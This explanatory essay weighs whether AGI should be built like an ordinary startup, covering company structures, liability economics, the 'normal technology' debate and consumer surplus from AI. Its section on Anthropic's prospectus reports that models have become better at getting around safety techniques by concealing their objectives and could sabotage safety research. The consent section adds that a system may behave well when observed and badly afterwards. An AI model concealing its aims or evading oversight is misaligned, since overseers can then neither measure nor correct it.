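# Should AGI be developed like an ordinary startup product, and who gets the benefits?

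## What would it mean to treat AGI differently from an ordinary startup?

Several frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, have declared artificial general intelligence (AGI) their goal. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave a much-quoted definition in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles that describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is economic and doesn't require consciousness. It is also loose, because the Charter doesn't say how to measure "most", which could refer to tasks, occupations or the wages they earn.

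OpenAI and Anthropic have both argued that the usual arrangements of a startup do not suit a technology as consequential as AGI, and both have promised benefits to humanity as a whole. A comparison with an ordinary startup makes it easier to see which arrangements they object to and how much they have given up.

### The ordinary venture

A young company rarely has profits, or property to secure a bank loan, so its founders raise money by selling shares. The buyers are typically venture capital funds, which invest on behalf of pension schemes, university endowments and wealthy families. Each share is a claim to a fraction of whatever the company turns out to be worth, with no upper limit.

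Most venture investments disappoint, and a few huge successes have to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups. Six fail outright, three return the original $10 million, and one grows fiftyfold. The fund finishes with $530 million, $500 million of it from one company. If returns had been capped at ten times the investment, the fund would have finished with $130 million, a poor return on $100 million after what may be a ten-year wait. Venture investors therefore tend to prefer a company that might become enormous to one that will probably do fairly well. They also have good reason to dislike caps on their returns, such as the one OpenAI set in 2019.

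Speed matters too. A startup spends its investors' money month by month and has to show growth before the money runs out, and the first company into a market often picks up the customers and staff that later arrivals want. Software makes haste cheap, because a company can release an unfinished product, watch what breaks and send out a correction the same night. That works well as long as the faults are small and reversible. OpenAI has its own version of the practice, with a different justification. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls it "iterative deployment" and argues that society needs time to understand each level of AI capability before the next one arrives. (Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive.)

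Limited liability affects how much risk owners are willing to take, because they can lose only what they paid for their shares, while their possible gain has no limit. If a company worth $2 billion causes $10 billion of damage, its stockholders lose their $2 billion, and the people it harmed aren't compensated for the other $8 billion unless an insurer or a government covers it.

The final question is whom the people in charge answer to. A company's board of directors chooses and supervises its chief executive. In a post on its own governance, Anthropic lists the usual ties between a board and a company's owners: stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in stock. Nobody else has the right to elect, remove or sue the directors.

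Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, they owe it to the corporation and its stockholders. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), which states the rule strictly, directors of a conventional corporation may consider other people's interests only so far as this benefits stockholders financially. Anthropic says lawyers still debate this point, but observes that the ways directors are held accountable push them toward stockholders' financial interests whoever is right. In practice, the rule leaves directors a good deal of room. A board can spend heavily on safety if accidents would drive customers away. Directors have less room when a harm falls on outsiders who are not customers and cannot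 make the company pay, which economists call an externality.

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, argued in a lawsuit that directors' duty to stockholders should cover externalities. Because many investors now hold small pieces of hundreds of companies, he said, directors should serve them as owners of the whole economy and refrain from profitable acts that damage it. Judge Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the suit in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe their duty to stockholders as stockholders of that one company, whatever else those stockholders own.

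Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used Twitter's sale as an example in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). In his view, even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, they would have breached their duty by refusing his offer, because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

American law offers two main ways out of this position. One is the nonprofit, which has no owners. It may charge for its services and run a surplus, but it has to spend the surplus on its stated purpose, and its directors owe their duty to that purpose. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, an appeal against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a typical formula from the company's founding documents, which say that the organisation does not exist for "the private gain of any person". A state's attorney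 general can sue a charity for straying from its purpose.

The other way out is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a form that Delaware introduced in 2013. A PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders, but section 365 of the Delaware Code requires its directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. A PBC's board could have weighed Musk's fitness against the price he offered. In July 2026, a Delaware judge ruled for the first time on the duties of PBC directors, in a case about the sale of a company, according to Wilson Sonsini lawyers in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

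The statute sets no weights for the interests that directors must balance. Under it, directors also owe no duty to a member of the public merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit. Anthropic, itself a PBC, concedes that this legal form lets directors consider the public's interests but doesn't make them answerable to the public.

### More care, different control, a different division of the gains

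"Treating AGI differently" can mean at least three things, and a company can do any one of them without the other two.

The most obvious difference is more care in building AGI, with longer testing, outside inspection, and a readiness to delay or abandon a release. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to giving independent evaluators permanent access to the company on the same footing as employees. The commitment did not change who held the company's votes or shares. A company owned entirely by venture funds, with a board they chose, could make the same promise, and might do so for purely commercial reasons.

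Control of a company belongs to whoever can appoint and remove the people who make its decisions. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, shows how a company can separate control from profits. Its Class T stock lets trustees with no financial stake elect a majority of the board, but carries no claim on profits. Class N stock, held mainly by the company's business partners, has the same economic rights as ordinary stock and almost no vote. The trustees' power over the board does not reduce the stockholders' share of profits. It also does not guarantee care, since trustees who favoured speed could elect directors who favoured it too.

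How a company shares its gains is separate from how it develops AGI. ABC News reports that Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a fund for public benefit and that its founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. The owners of a conventional company could make the same pledges while keeping a board that answers only to investors and rushing out products as before.

How carefully AGI should be built, who should control it and who should profit from it are separate questions, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the others. Evidence that AGI could cause a catastrophe is directly relevant to how carefully a company should build it. It is also relevant to who should be in charge if there is reason to think that investors' representatives would take too little care. It is much less clear that it has anything to do with who should receive the profits.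 The companies' statements repeatedly use the phrase "benefits all of humanity", which is vague enough to cover a safe technology, a cheap subscription, a cash payment or a vote.

### Where the view came from

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders, among them Altman, Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever, wanted a leading research institution that would put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) said it aimed to build "value for everyone rather than shareholders" through research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, of which the founders expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. Because they expected to need so little money, they gave up little by choosing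 a nonprofit. OpenAI had no stockholders to press its directors for profit or to collect it, so that choice changed both who controlled the organization and who would receive the gains.

OpenAI's early statements were inconsistent about what it would distribute. In its announcement, OpenAI spoke of spreading AI itself "as broadly and evenly" as possible. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), published the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, contains a copy of the announcement with the wording "as is possible safely", a qualification absent from OpenAI's page today. In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI instead spoke of spreading AI's benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible. These promises differ because a company could give everyone access to its models and keep all the profit, or withhold a dangerous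 model and share what it earns from it.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter was the fullest early statement of this view. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", OpenAI committed to using any influence it gained over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Most of the clause concerns how people will use AGI. It does not promise income or ownership, or specify a sum of money or recipients.

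The Charter's next sentence is "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." In an ordinary company, the people to whom directors owe that duty can sue when directors neglect it, but humanity cannot. The nearest legal equivalent is the duty of a charity's directors to its purpose, which an attorney general can enforce, so the sentence had some legal basis as long as OpenAI's nonprofit was in charge. The Charter also anticipates trouble over money, saying that OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promising to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. It also commits OpenAI to do safety research and to stop competing with a responsible rival that comes close to AGI first.

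The Charter remains on OpenAI's website, but the later statement of principles that Altman published in April 2026 has no clause on fiduciary duty. In it, he ties broad prosperity to cheap and plentiful access to AI, and suggests that governments may need "new economic models" so that everyone can share in the wealth AI creates.

Anthropic took a different route, as a for-profit company with a public purpose. Siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, according to Martin Cid Magazine's *Anthropic files to go public*. Willison (2026), a software developer who looked through its certificates of incorporation, found that the 2021 version committed it to developing advanced AI responsibly "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity". Neither phrase covers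 how profits are divided. Anthropic's early difference from an ordinary startup was in who would control it. Its 2021 investment documents already provided for a committee, the forerunner of today's trustees, that would eventually elect directors.

Anthropic argued for treating AGI differently because of its externalities, meaning its effects on people who have no contract with the company developing it. Anthropic's leaders expected standard governance to protect these people less as the effects grew, and they thought AI's effects might be larger than any before. They intended the special arrangements only for extreme events, and wrote that public benefit and commercial success do not conflict in most daily decisions.

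OpenAI had once expected to spend a fraction of $1 billion. By 2025 it wanted hundreds of billions of dollars for computing, and perhaps trillions later. That May, Altman began a letter to employees, which OpenAI (2025) published with its plan for a new structure, with "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." In the same letter he announced that the company was giving up its limit on investors' profits and "moving to a normal capital structure where everyone has stock". He explained that the limit had suited a time when one AGI project looked likely to dominate, but not "a world of many great AGI companies".

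The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, because the first can refer to control, which the nonprofit was to keep, and the second to the division of the gains. The nonprofit would also become a large stockholder, with money to spend on health, education and science, but its money would now come in the same way as every other investor's. When the company completed the change in October 2025, the nonprofit received 26% of the stock. OpenAI's *Our structure* describes all stockholders as owning the same traditional shares, which rise in value together. Altman's letter mainly associated "benefits all of humanity" with getting powerful tools into as many hands as possible, which ordinary technology companies also want.

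Anthropic has since become more like an ordinary company. In November 2026 it sold shares to the general public for the first time, in an initial public offering (IPO) of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the industry, read the prospectus closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the company wanted to claim a "Big Mission" while sounding "as much as possible like a normal company".

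OpenAI filed confidential paperwork for an IPO in June 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). In September, Altman ruled out going public that year. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI had put up with its "incredibly complicated structure" for moments like this one, when it might have to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". He still expects the company to go public when it is ready. Its nonprofit would then have to defend such decisions to many more stockholders, while the value of its own 26% stake rose and fell with theirs.

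## Why might AGI need more care than an ordinary product?

Altman's remark about decisions that do not obviously serve shareholders assumes that AGI will sometimes set a company's profits against everyone else's safety. Many products do this on a small scale. The argument for expecting it on a much larger one usually runs as follows:

1. AGI could do very great harm.
2. Much of the harm would fall on people who never agreed to run the risk.
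3. Some of it would be permanent, so a company can't rely on releasing a product first and fixing it later.
4. The company keeps its share of the gains but could not pay for the worst losses.
5. A company that follows ordinary commercial incentives will therefore take too little care.

The reasoning about payment and incentives is standard economics and applies to oil tankers too. The claims that the harm would be huge, involuntary and permanent are about AI in particular, and people dispute them much more.

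### Harm the company does not pay for

A factory that dumps waste in a river harms the people downstream. This harm is an externality: the owner doesn't pay for it, so he dumps more than he would if he did. The usual legal remedy is liability. If courts make the factory compensate those people, the owner has a financial reason to take their losses into account.

Liability gives a company too little reason to be careful when the damage it could cause exceeds everything it owns. Lawyers call someone who can't pay what a court awards "judgment proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. Because the utility can lose only its $100 million, it may build a plant that isn't worth the risk,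 and then spend too little on running it safely.

Let x be spending on care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as x rises, and L the loss if an accident happens. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x)L, so society should keep spending until the last dollar of care prevents just one dollar of expected loss. A company that owns y, which is less than L, and cares only about its average outcome will minimise x + p(x)y instead. It counts only the first y dollars of the loss, so it stops spending sooner, and if y is small enough it spends nothing.

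A company that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy liability insurance. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 liability, and seven-tenths of his premium covers losses he would never have had to pay. Insurance also improves safety only if the insurer can see how careful its customer is and charge accordingly. An insurer can check sprinklers more easily than staff training, and the training of an AI model is probably even harder to check.

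Shavell (2005) considers whether a government could instead forbid dangerous activities to anyone who does not own enough to pay for the damage. AGI could cause such large losses that a company might have to hold several trillion dollars to qualify. That would exclude nearly every company, including those whose products were worth the risk. Compulsory insurance has a similar limit. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

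### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, a company is deciding whether to release a new model. The release would earn the company $10 billion and bring other people benefits worth $40 billion, but it also carries a 2% chance of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The company could lose at most $100 billion, and nobody would compensate the victims for the rest.

The company's expected loss is 2% of $100 billion, or $2 billion, which leaves it with an expected net gain of $8 billion. For society as a whole, including the company, the gain is $50 billion and the expected loss is 2% of $5 trillion, or $100 billion. Directors looking after their stockholders would therefore approve a release with an expected net loss to society of $50 billion. The table shows the results at other probabilities.

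| Chance of disaster | Company expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | −$2 billion | −$550 billion |
| 2% | +$8 billion | −$50 billion |
| 1% | +$9 billion | $0 |
| 0.5% | +$9.5 billion | +$25 billion |
| 0.1% | +$9.9 billion | +$45 billion |

Society should refuse any release with a risk above 1%, but the company has no financial reason to refuse until the risk passes 10%. Between those figures, an ordinary company would release a model it ought to hold back. Below 1%, the company and society both gain from a release, so the company needs no motive beyond profit to make the right decision.

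The company would still spend too little on safety. Suppose extra testing costs $1.5 billion and cuts the risk from 2% to 1%. That reduction is worth $50 billion to society but only $1 billion to the company, so the company skips the tests. This assumes strict liability, under which the company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than a court thinks proper. If the court's standard includes the extra tests, the company will spend $1.5 billion on them to avoid its entire expected liability of $2 billion. Shavell proves more generally that negligence rules reduce the judgment-proof problem. But the court has to know what proper care is, and for a new kind of AI system there may be no settled standard.

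The result also depends on how much the company has to lose. In the example, it collects a fifth of the benefits and bears a fiftieth of the damage. If it had $1 trillion to lose, it would also bear a fifth of the damage, and it would decide against release once the risk of disaster passed 1%, the same threshold as society's. A company as rich as Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, is closer to this position than a startup. But a company's market value overstates what victims could collect, because much of it is expected future profits, which a disaster might wipe out.

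Making the company pay for all the harm would not solve the problem either. A company that could pay the full $5 trillion, but still collected only $10 billion of the benefits, would refuse any release with a risk above 0.2%. At a 0.5% risk, it would expect to lose $15 billion, so it would hold back a model from which society expected to gain $25 billion. This excess caution would also hurt outsiders, who would lose their share of the benefits.

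Money is a poor measure of the worst case. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be nobody to compensate. The company's owners would die too, so they have a personal reason to be careful that the figures don't include. They might still misjudge the risk, or think it pointless to hold back if a rival would go ahead. With very large losses, the argument also depends on tiny probabilities. If the harm were a thousand times greater, society would expect to lose from any release with a risk above 0.001%, and it is hard to see what test could show that a system was that safe.

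### What Anthropic told investors

The 2% and $5 trillion are invented, and nobody can measure the real figures. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, is one of the fullest accounts of what a frontier company thinks could go wrong. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta. Length is weak evidence of danger, though. Few people fear that quantum computers will end civilisation, yet the quantum-computing company Quantinuum came second in the same comparison, with 50,400 words.

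According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. It says that autonomous systems could do harm at scale without human intervention, and that criminals already use AI to find software flaws and write malware. It adds that misuse in biology could be worse.

Some of the risks arise before Anthropic releases a model. Its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one whose aims differ from those its developers intended, could undermine this work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it less able to measure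 their alignment. Ortutay also highlights the company's warning that its models may develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place.

A company has good reason to list every risk its lawyers can think of in a prospectus, because investors may sue over an omission. Anthropic's prospectus is therefore better evidence that the company considers these harms possible than that it considers them likely. But people at Anthropic say similar things when no securities lawyer requires it. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, by Nolan's account. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that a researcher resigned from the company in September 2026, warning that frontier companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction above 10%. These are personal judgments about AI as a whole,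 not estimates of the risk of any particular release, so they can't simply replace the 2% in the example.

In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (Chakravorti, 2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objects that the prospectus treats catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic and doesn't add up the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. He points out that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of professional skills. With Oxfam, he has compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records who was harmed. Its cases include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker whose job was to label traumatic material. He wants Anthropic to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", saying among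 other things who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

The criticism is stronger for these everyday harms than for catastrophes. Anthropic tells investors that AI could concentrate wealth and power in ways that harm society. A prospectus is also meant to inform people who are buying shares, so much of the fault lies with what the law requires, not with Anthropic's drafting. Still, the difference Chakravorti describes reflects an externality. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its safety measures may fall behind its models, which lists the consequences as safety incidents, regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to "our business". Investors can use that list to value the shares, but it doesn't show how much harm might fall on people who own none.

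### Consent and second chances

A large AI accident could harm most of the world, including people who have never used the technology. Like people who live under a flight path, they would not have chosen the risk. That is a serious objection to letting a company decide alone. However, drivers endanger pedestrians every day without asking them, and societies manage such risks through laws and elections because nobody could obtain each person's consent. The lack of consent is therefore a better argument for public decisions than for an unusual company, since trustees who own no shares in a company haven't asked the public's permission either.

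The claim about permanent harm matters more to a company's daily work. A company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) once people have downloaded them, or stop a pandemic by withdrawing the model that helped someone start it. OpenAI's iterative deployment could expose faults while they are small, and should work if early failures resemble the later, worse ones. It offers less protection against a system that behaves well under observation and badly afterwards, so Anthropic's warning about models that conceal their objectives is important.

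Delay can do permanent harm too. If a model would help doctors save lives, patients it could have saved will die while the company tests it, and those deaths are as permanent as deaths from an accident. A careful company has to compare the harm from waiting with the harm from releasing too early. Because both can be irreversible, irreversibility alone doesn't show which is worse.

### The "normal technology" objection

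The best-known case against treating AI as exceptional is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species that may become superintelligent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they wrote that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, but that it would not have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as exceptional.

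Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that AI will change the economy slowly. He describes four stages: researchers improve the models, companies turn them into products, the first users adopt them, and organisations rebuild their work around them. He expects the last stage to take decades. Factories were similarly slow to benefit from electricity. Owners who replaced a central steam engine with an electric one gained little at first, and it took about 40 years to work out that electricity could carry power to any part of the building, which allowed different layouts, training and labour laws. If AI spreads in the same way, people will meet its failures gradually and have time to correct them, which makes the third premise of the argument for extra care much weaker.

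Slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, because attackers can misuse AI without waiting for businesses to reorganise around it. The journalist Derek Thompson pressed this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He agreed that growth and employment still looked normal, but asked what would happen if AI began to improve itself, and noted that cars "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". Kapoor and Narayanan answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

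Kapoor and Narayanan recommend building resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. When self-spreading computer worms first appeared, they write, attackers had such an advantage that teenagers could bring down major websites. Developers responded by finding and fixing flaws faster, and some paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not restrict access to computers in response. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan propose better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not AI was involved.

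Kapoor and Narayanan think restricting AI itself has more drawbacks and achieves less. Controls on nuclear weapons work partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they expect rivals to match the best models within months. They don't rule out precaution, but they want stronger justification for it when the harm is unproven, when the burden falls on people who did not cause the harm, or when governments bypass their normal procedures.

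Most of Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is an objection to government restrictions. A company that delays its own product doesn't restrict anyone else's liberty or need emergency powers, so it can be more cautious than they would want the state to be. Their point about rivals still applies to companies, because holding a model back for six months achieves little unless someone uses that time to repair vulnerable systems.

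The two have since moved some way towards their opponents on how transformative AI may be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a new research organisation in November and set out four theses. They consider advanced AI transformative. They expect the pace of its effects to be limited more by human and organisational change than by the models' capabilities. They want existing institutions kept as a source of stability but seriously reformed. On risk, they favour many kinds of defence, centred on resilience, with alignment as only one part. They also take seriously the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research and each model helps to build a better one. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced on open-ended problems. They sensibly intend to repeat the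 tests with newer models, since such results date quickly.

The longest reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. It argues that the boldest users, rather than careful institutions, determine how quickly a technology spreads. Hospitals have been slow to buy AI tools for predicting sepsis, but one survey found that 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Another found that lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor counter that such figures include people who use AI very little. One survey found that 40% of American adults used AI in August 2024, but it also implied that AI accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

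The dispute over evidence is harder to settle. Narayanan and Kapoor say that estimates of catastrophic risk have no proper basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, a figure such as Amodei's is little more than a statement of his belief. The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. It gives the example of early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic too speculative to plan for because the virus had not yet spread widely outside China. It also argues that using AI for defence fails if the defenders' systems are misaligned as well as the attackers'. It ends by urging people to prepare for a world of reckless AI companies and very fast adoption, in which humanity gets "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk.

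*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk by writers from both camps, defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, do not expect strong AGI soon because they think building it will require long experience in the real world. But they accept that if someone developed and deployed it within a decade, things "would not be normal at all". Both camps also agree that alignment is unsolved, that tests often miss misalignment, and that companies should not give AI control of critical systems.

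That concession makes the objection much narrower. The normal-technology view gives good reason to doubt that every current chatbot needs an extraordinary company to develop it, or that AGI will arrive suddenly. But it doesn't show that AGI would be safe with an ordinary company if it arrived suddenly, and several frontier companies say they are trying to build it soon.

### Drugs, aircraft and nuclear power

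Another objection is that AGI's danger is no reason to prefer one kind of company over another to build it. Profit-seeking companies make drugs and aircraft and run nuclear power stations. A drug company has to prove to a regulator that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, but nobody expects the company to cap its investors' returns or let independent trustees choose its board. The trials, Narayanan notes, often involve thousands of people and take 10 to 15 years. Aircraft makers need approval for their designs, and nuclear operators need a licence to build and run a plant.

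Nuclear power is especially relevant because it raises the problem that Shavell described. American law requires plant operators to carry insurance and to contribute to a common fund if an accident at any plant costs more than that insurance covers, and then limits what they owe. The operators can remain ordinary companies because the state makes the crucial decisions about safety and payment. Unlike a company's promise, regulation also binds other companies, including careless ones.

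Supporters of special company structures reply that AI has no regulation of this kind yet. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, who helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, report that the company's founders acknowledged that outside laws and norms had yet to limit AI companies as they limit makers of other powerful technologies. California has since required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require a licence before release. Even Kapoor and Narayanan, who oppose licensing, complain in their second Knight First Amendment Institute essay that Washington has taken no concrete action on transparency and auditing, which both camps support.

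A drug also stays the same during a ten-year trial, while an AI company may replace its best model several times in one year. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in *Import AI 458* (2026) that slowing AI down would likely be good if the world could coordinate it, but that without coordination companies are developing it at "breakneck" speed. If Anthropic itself may be unable to keep its safety measures in step with its models, a regulator who learns about those models later will find it harder. A licence to sell would also not cover harm that a model does inside the company before release. Regulators would need access during development, as nuclear inspectors have during construction, and they would still depend on the company's engineers to tell them the truth.

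When there is little law, a company has a reason to restrain itself, but not necessarily a reason to change who owns or controls it. The argument for different control also depends on the claim that a board answerable to investors would abandon safety measures when they became expensive. The worked example shows only when the board would have a financial motive to do so. According to Morley and colleagues, Anthropic's founders believe that safety and commercial success go together. To the extent that the founders are right, investors will want care too, and the special structure matters only where safety and commercial success conflict.

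The need for self-restraint should also shrink as the law catches up. Thompson considers an early period of "safety chaos" normal for a new technology, citing American meatpacking and coal mining. Workers there suffered for years before regulators imposed order, but their injuries did not prevent later reform. With AGI, an accident before regulators act might be too large to learn from.

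## Would an ordinary market spread AGI's benefits by itself?

Most of the value of past inventions went to people who neither made them nor owned shares in the companies that sold them, and companies didn't have to promise to share it. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the value their innovations created for society. Consumers got most of the rest, largely through lower prices. If AGI followed the same pattern, the companies' profits would be a small share of the gains, and it would matter much less who received those profits.

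### How Nordhaus reached 2.2%

Nordhaus used national figures on productivity, prices and profits for American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001, rather than data on individual inventions. When an innovation cuts a company's costs, the company can hold its price and keep the saving as extra profit, unless competition forces it to pass the saving on. Nordhaus could therefore use the link between productivity growth and profits to estimate how much innovators kept. He estimated that they initially kept about 7% of the saving, and that this extra profit shrank by about a fifth each year as rivals caught up.

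Suppose a new process permanently saves $100 million a year. On these figures, the company that invented it keeps $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and less than $1 million by the tenth, while the process still saves $100 million a year. If we discount future amounts by 9% a year, the company's share of the total savings is about 2.2%.

The estimate is an average across a whole economy over half a century, and some companies kept a far larger share. It also depends on separating the profits of innovation from ordinary profits, which is hard to do with national statistics. It doesn't show which consumers received the other 98%. Even 2.2% could be a large sum. If AGI added $10 trillion a year to the world economy, that share would be $220 billion a year.

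The figure is hard to apply to AGI mainly because businesses needed human workers throughout the period, and most of the people who gained from lower prices had wages to spend.

### Copying and falling prices

An invention's value normally spreads in several ways. Rivals copy the invention, and competition lowers its price. Buyers gain whenever it is worth more to them than they pay. Workers with better tools produce more, and employers who want to hire them bid up their wages. Governments tax wages, profits and spending to pay for schools, pensions and help for people who earn little.

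Copying is fast in AI. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of these models, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A company with a lead of a few months can't charge monopoly prices for long, so on this evidence AI profits should erode faster than Nordhaus's rate of a fifth a year.

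The comparison covers only released models, and the leading companies have stronger ones that they keep to themselves. If AI comes to do most AI research, a three-month lead might become harder to close. Even if competitors could copy models perfectly, the computers that run them would still be scarce, and the owners of those computers could collect much of the money that model makers lose.

Prices have fallen steeply too. According to a summary of Korinek and McKelvey's *Measuring the AI Economy*, American spending on computing for AI grew by more than 140% a year in 2024 and 2025, while AI output, adjusted for quality, grew by more than 2,000% a year. At those rates, the cost of a unit of output falls by almost 90% a year. The quality adjustment draws on what developers charge for a fixed level of performance. Because the total includes training and research, customers' bills may not have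 fallen by that much, but the decline clearly supports the case for ordinary markets.

The companies' accounts are harder to interpret. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company still had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit in the previous quarter, and mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts. Anthropic isn't yet collecting a monopolist's profits, but startups often lose money while they win customers and raise prices afterwards. It has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, which it can afford only if its revenue keeps growing quickly.

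### What users gain

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a buyer would pay for something and its price. Someone who would pay $50 a month for a chatbot and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. If the chatbot is free, the whole $50 is surplus, and almost none of it appears in national income.

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) measured this surplus by asking about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month for a sum between $1 and $500, chosen at random for each person. The share who refused at each price gave a demand curve. The average user wanted $124.50, up from $98 in July 2025. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and 12 months, that comes to $172 billion a year. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, which tracks the same measure, gives $183 billion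 for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the value per user fell slightly.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare their $172 billion surplus estimate with the research firm Gartner's forecast of $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for 2025. They see the ratio of about 12 to 1 as consistent with Nordhaus. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article in which Collis and Brynjolfsson had found a similar gap for 2024, between $97 billion of surplus and roughly $7 billion of American revenue.

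These figures support the case for the market, but with large qualifications. The answers were hypothetical, and people may say they would refuse money they would actually take. On the other hand, 12% turned down even $500, so the true average could be higher. The revenue figure leaves out sales to businesses, which have grown quickly, and revenue isn't profit.

Users also benefit unevenly, which the average doesn't show. Half of them would have given up AI for a month for $11.40 or less. If everyone valued it at $11.40, the total would be about $16 billion a year, so most of the $172 billion comes from a minority who value the tools very highly. Frequent use was the strongest predictor of a high valuation. Income was only weakly related to how much people valued AI, and the researchers found no link with having a college degree.

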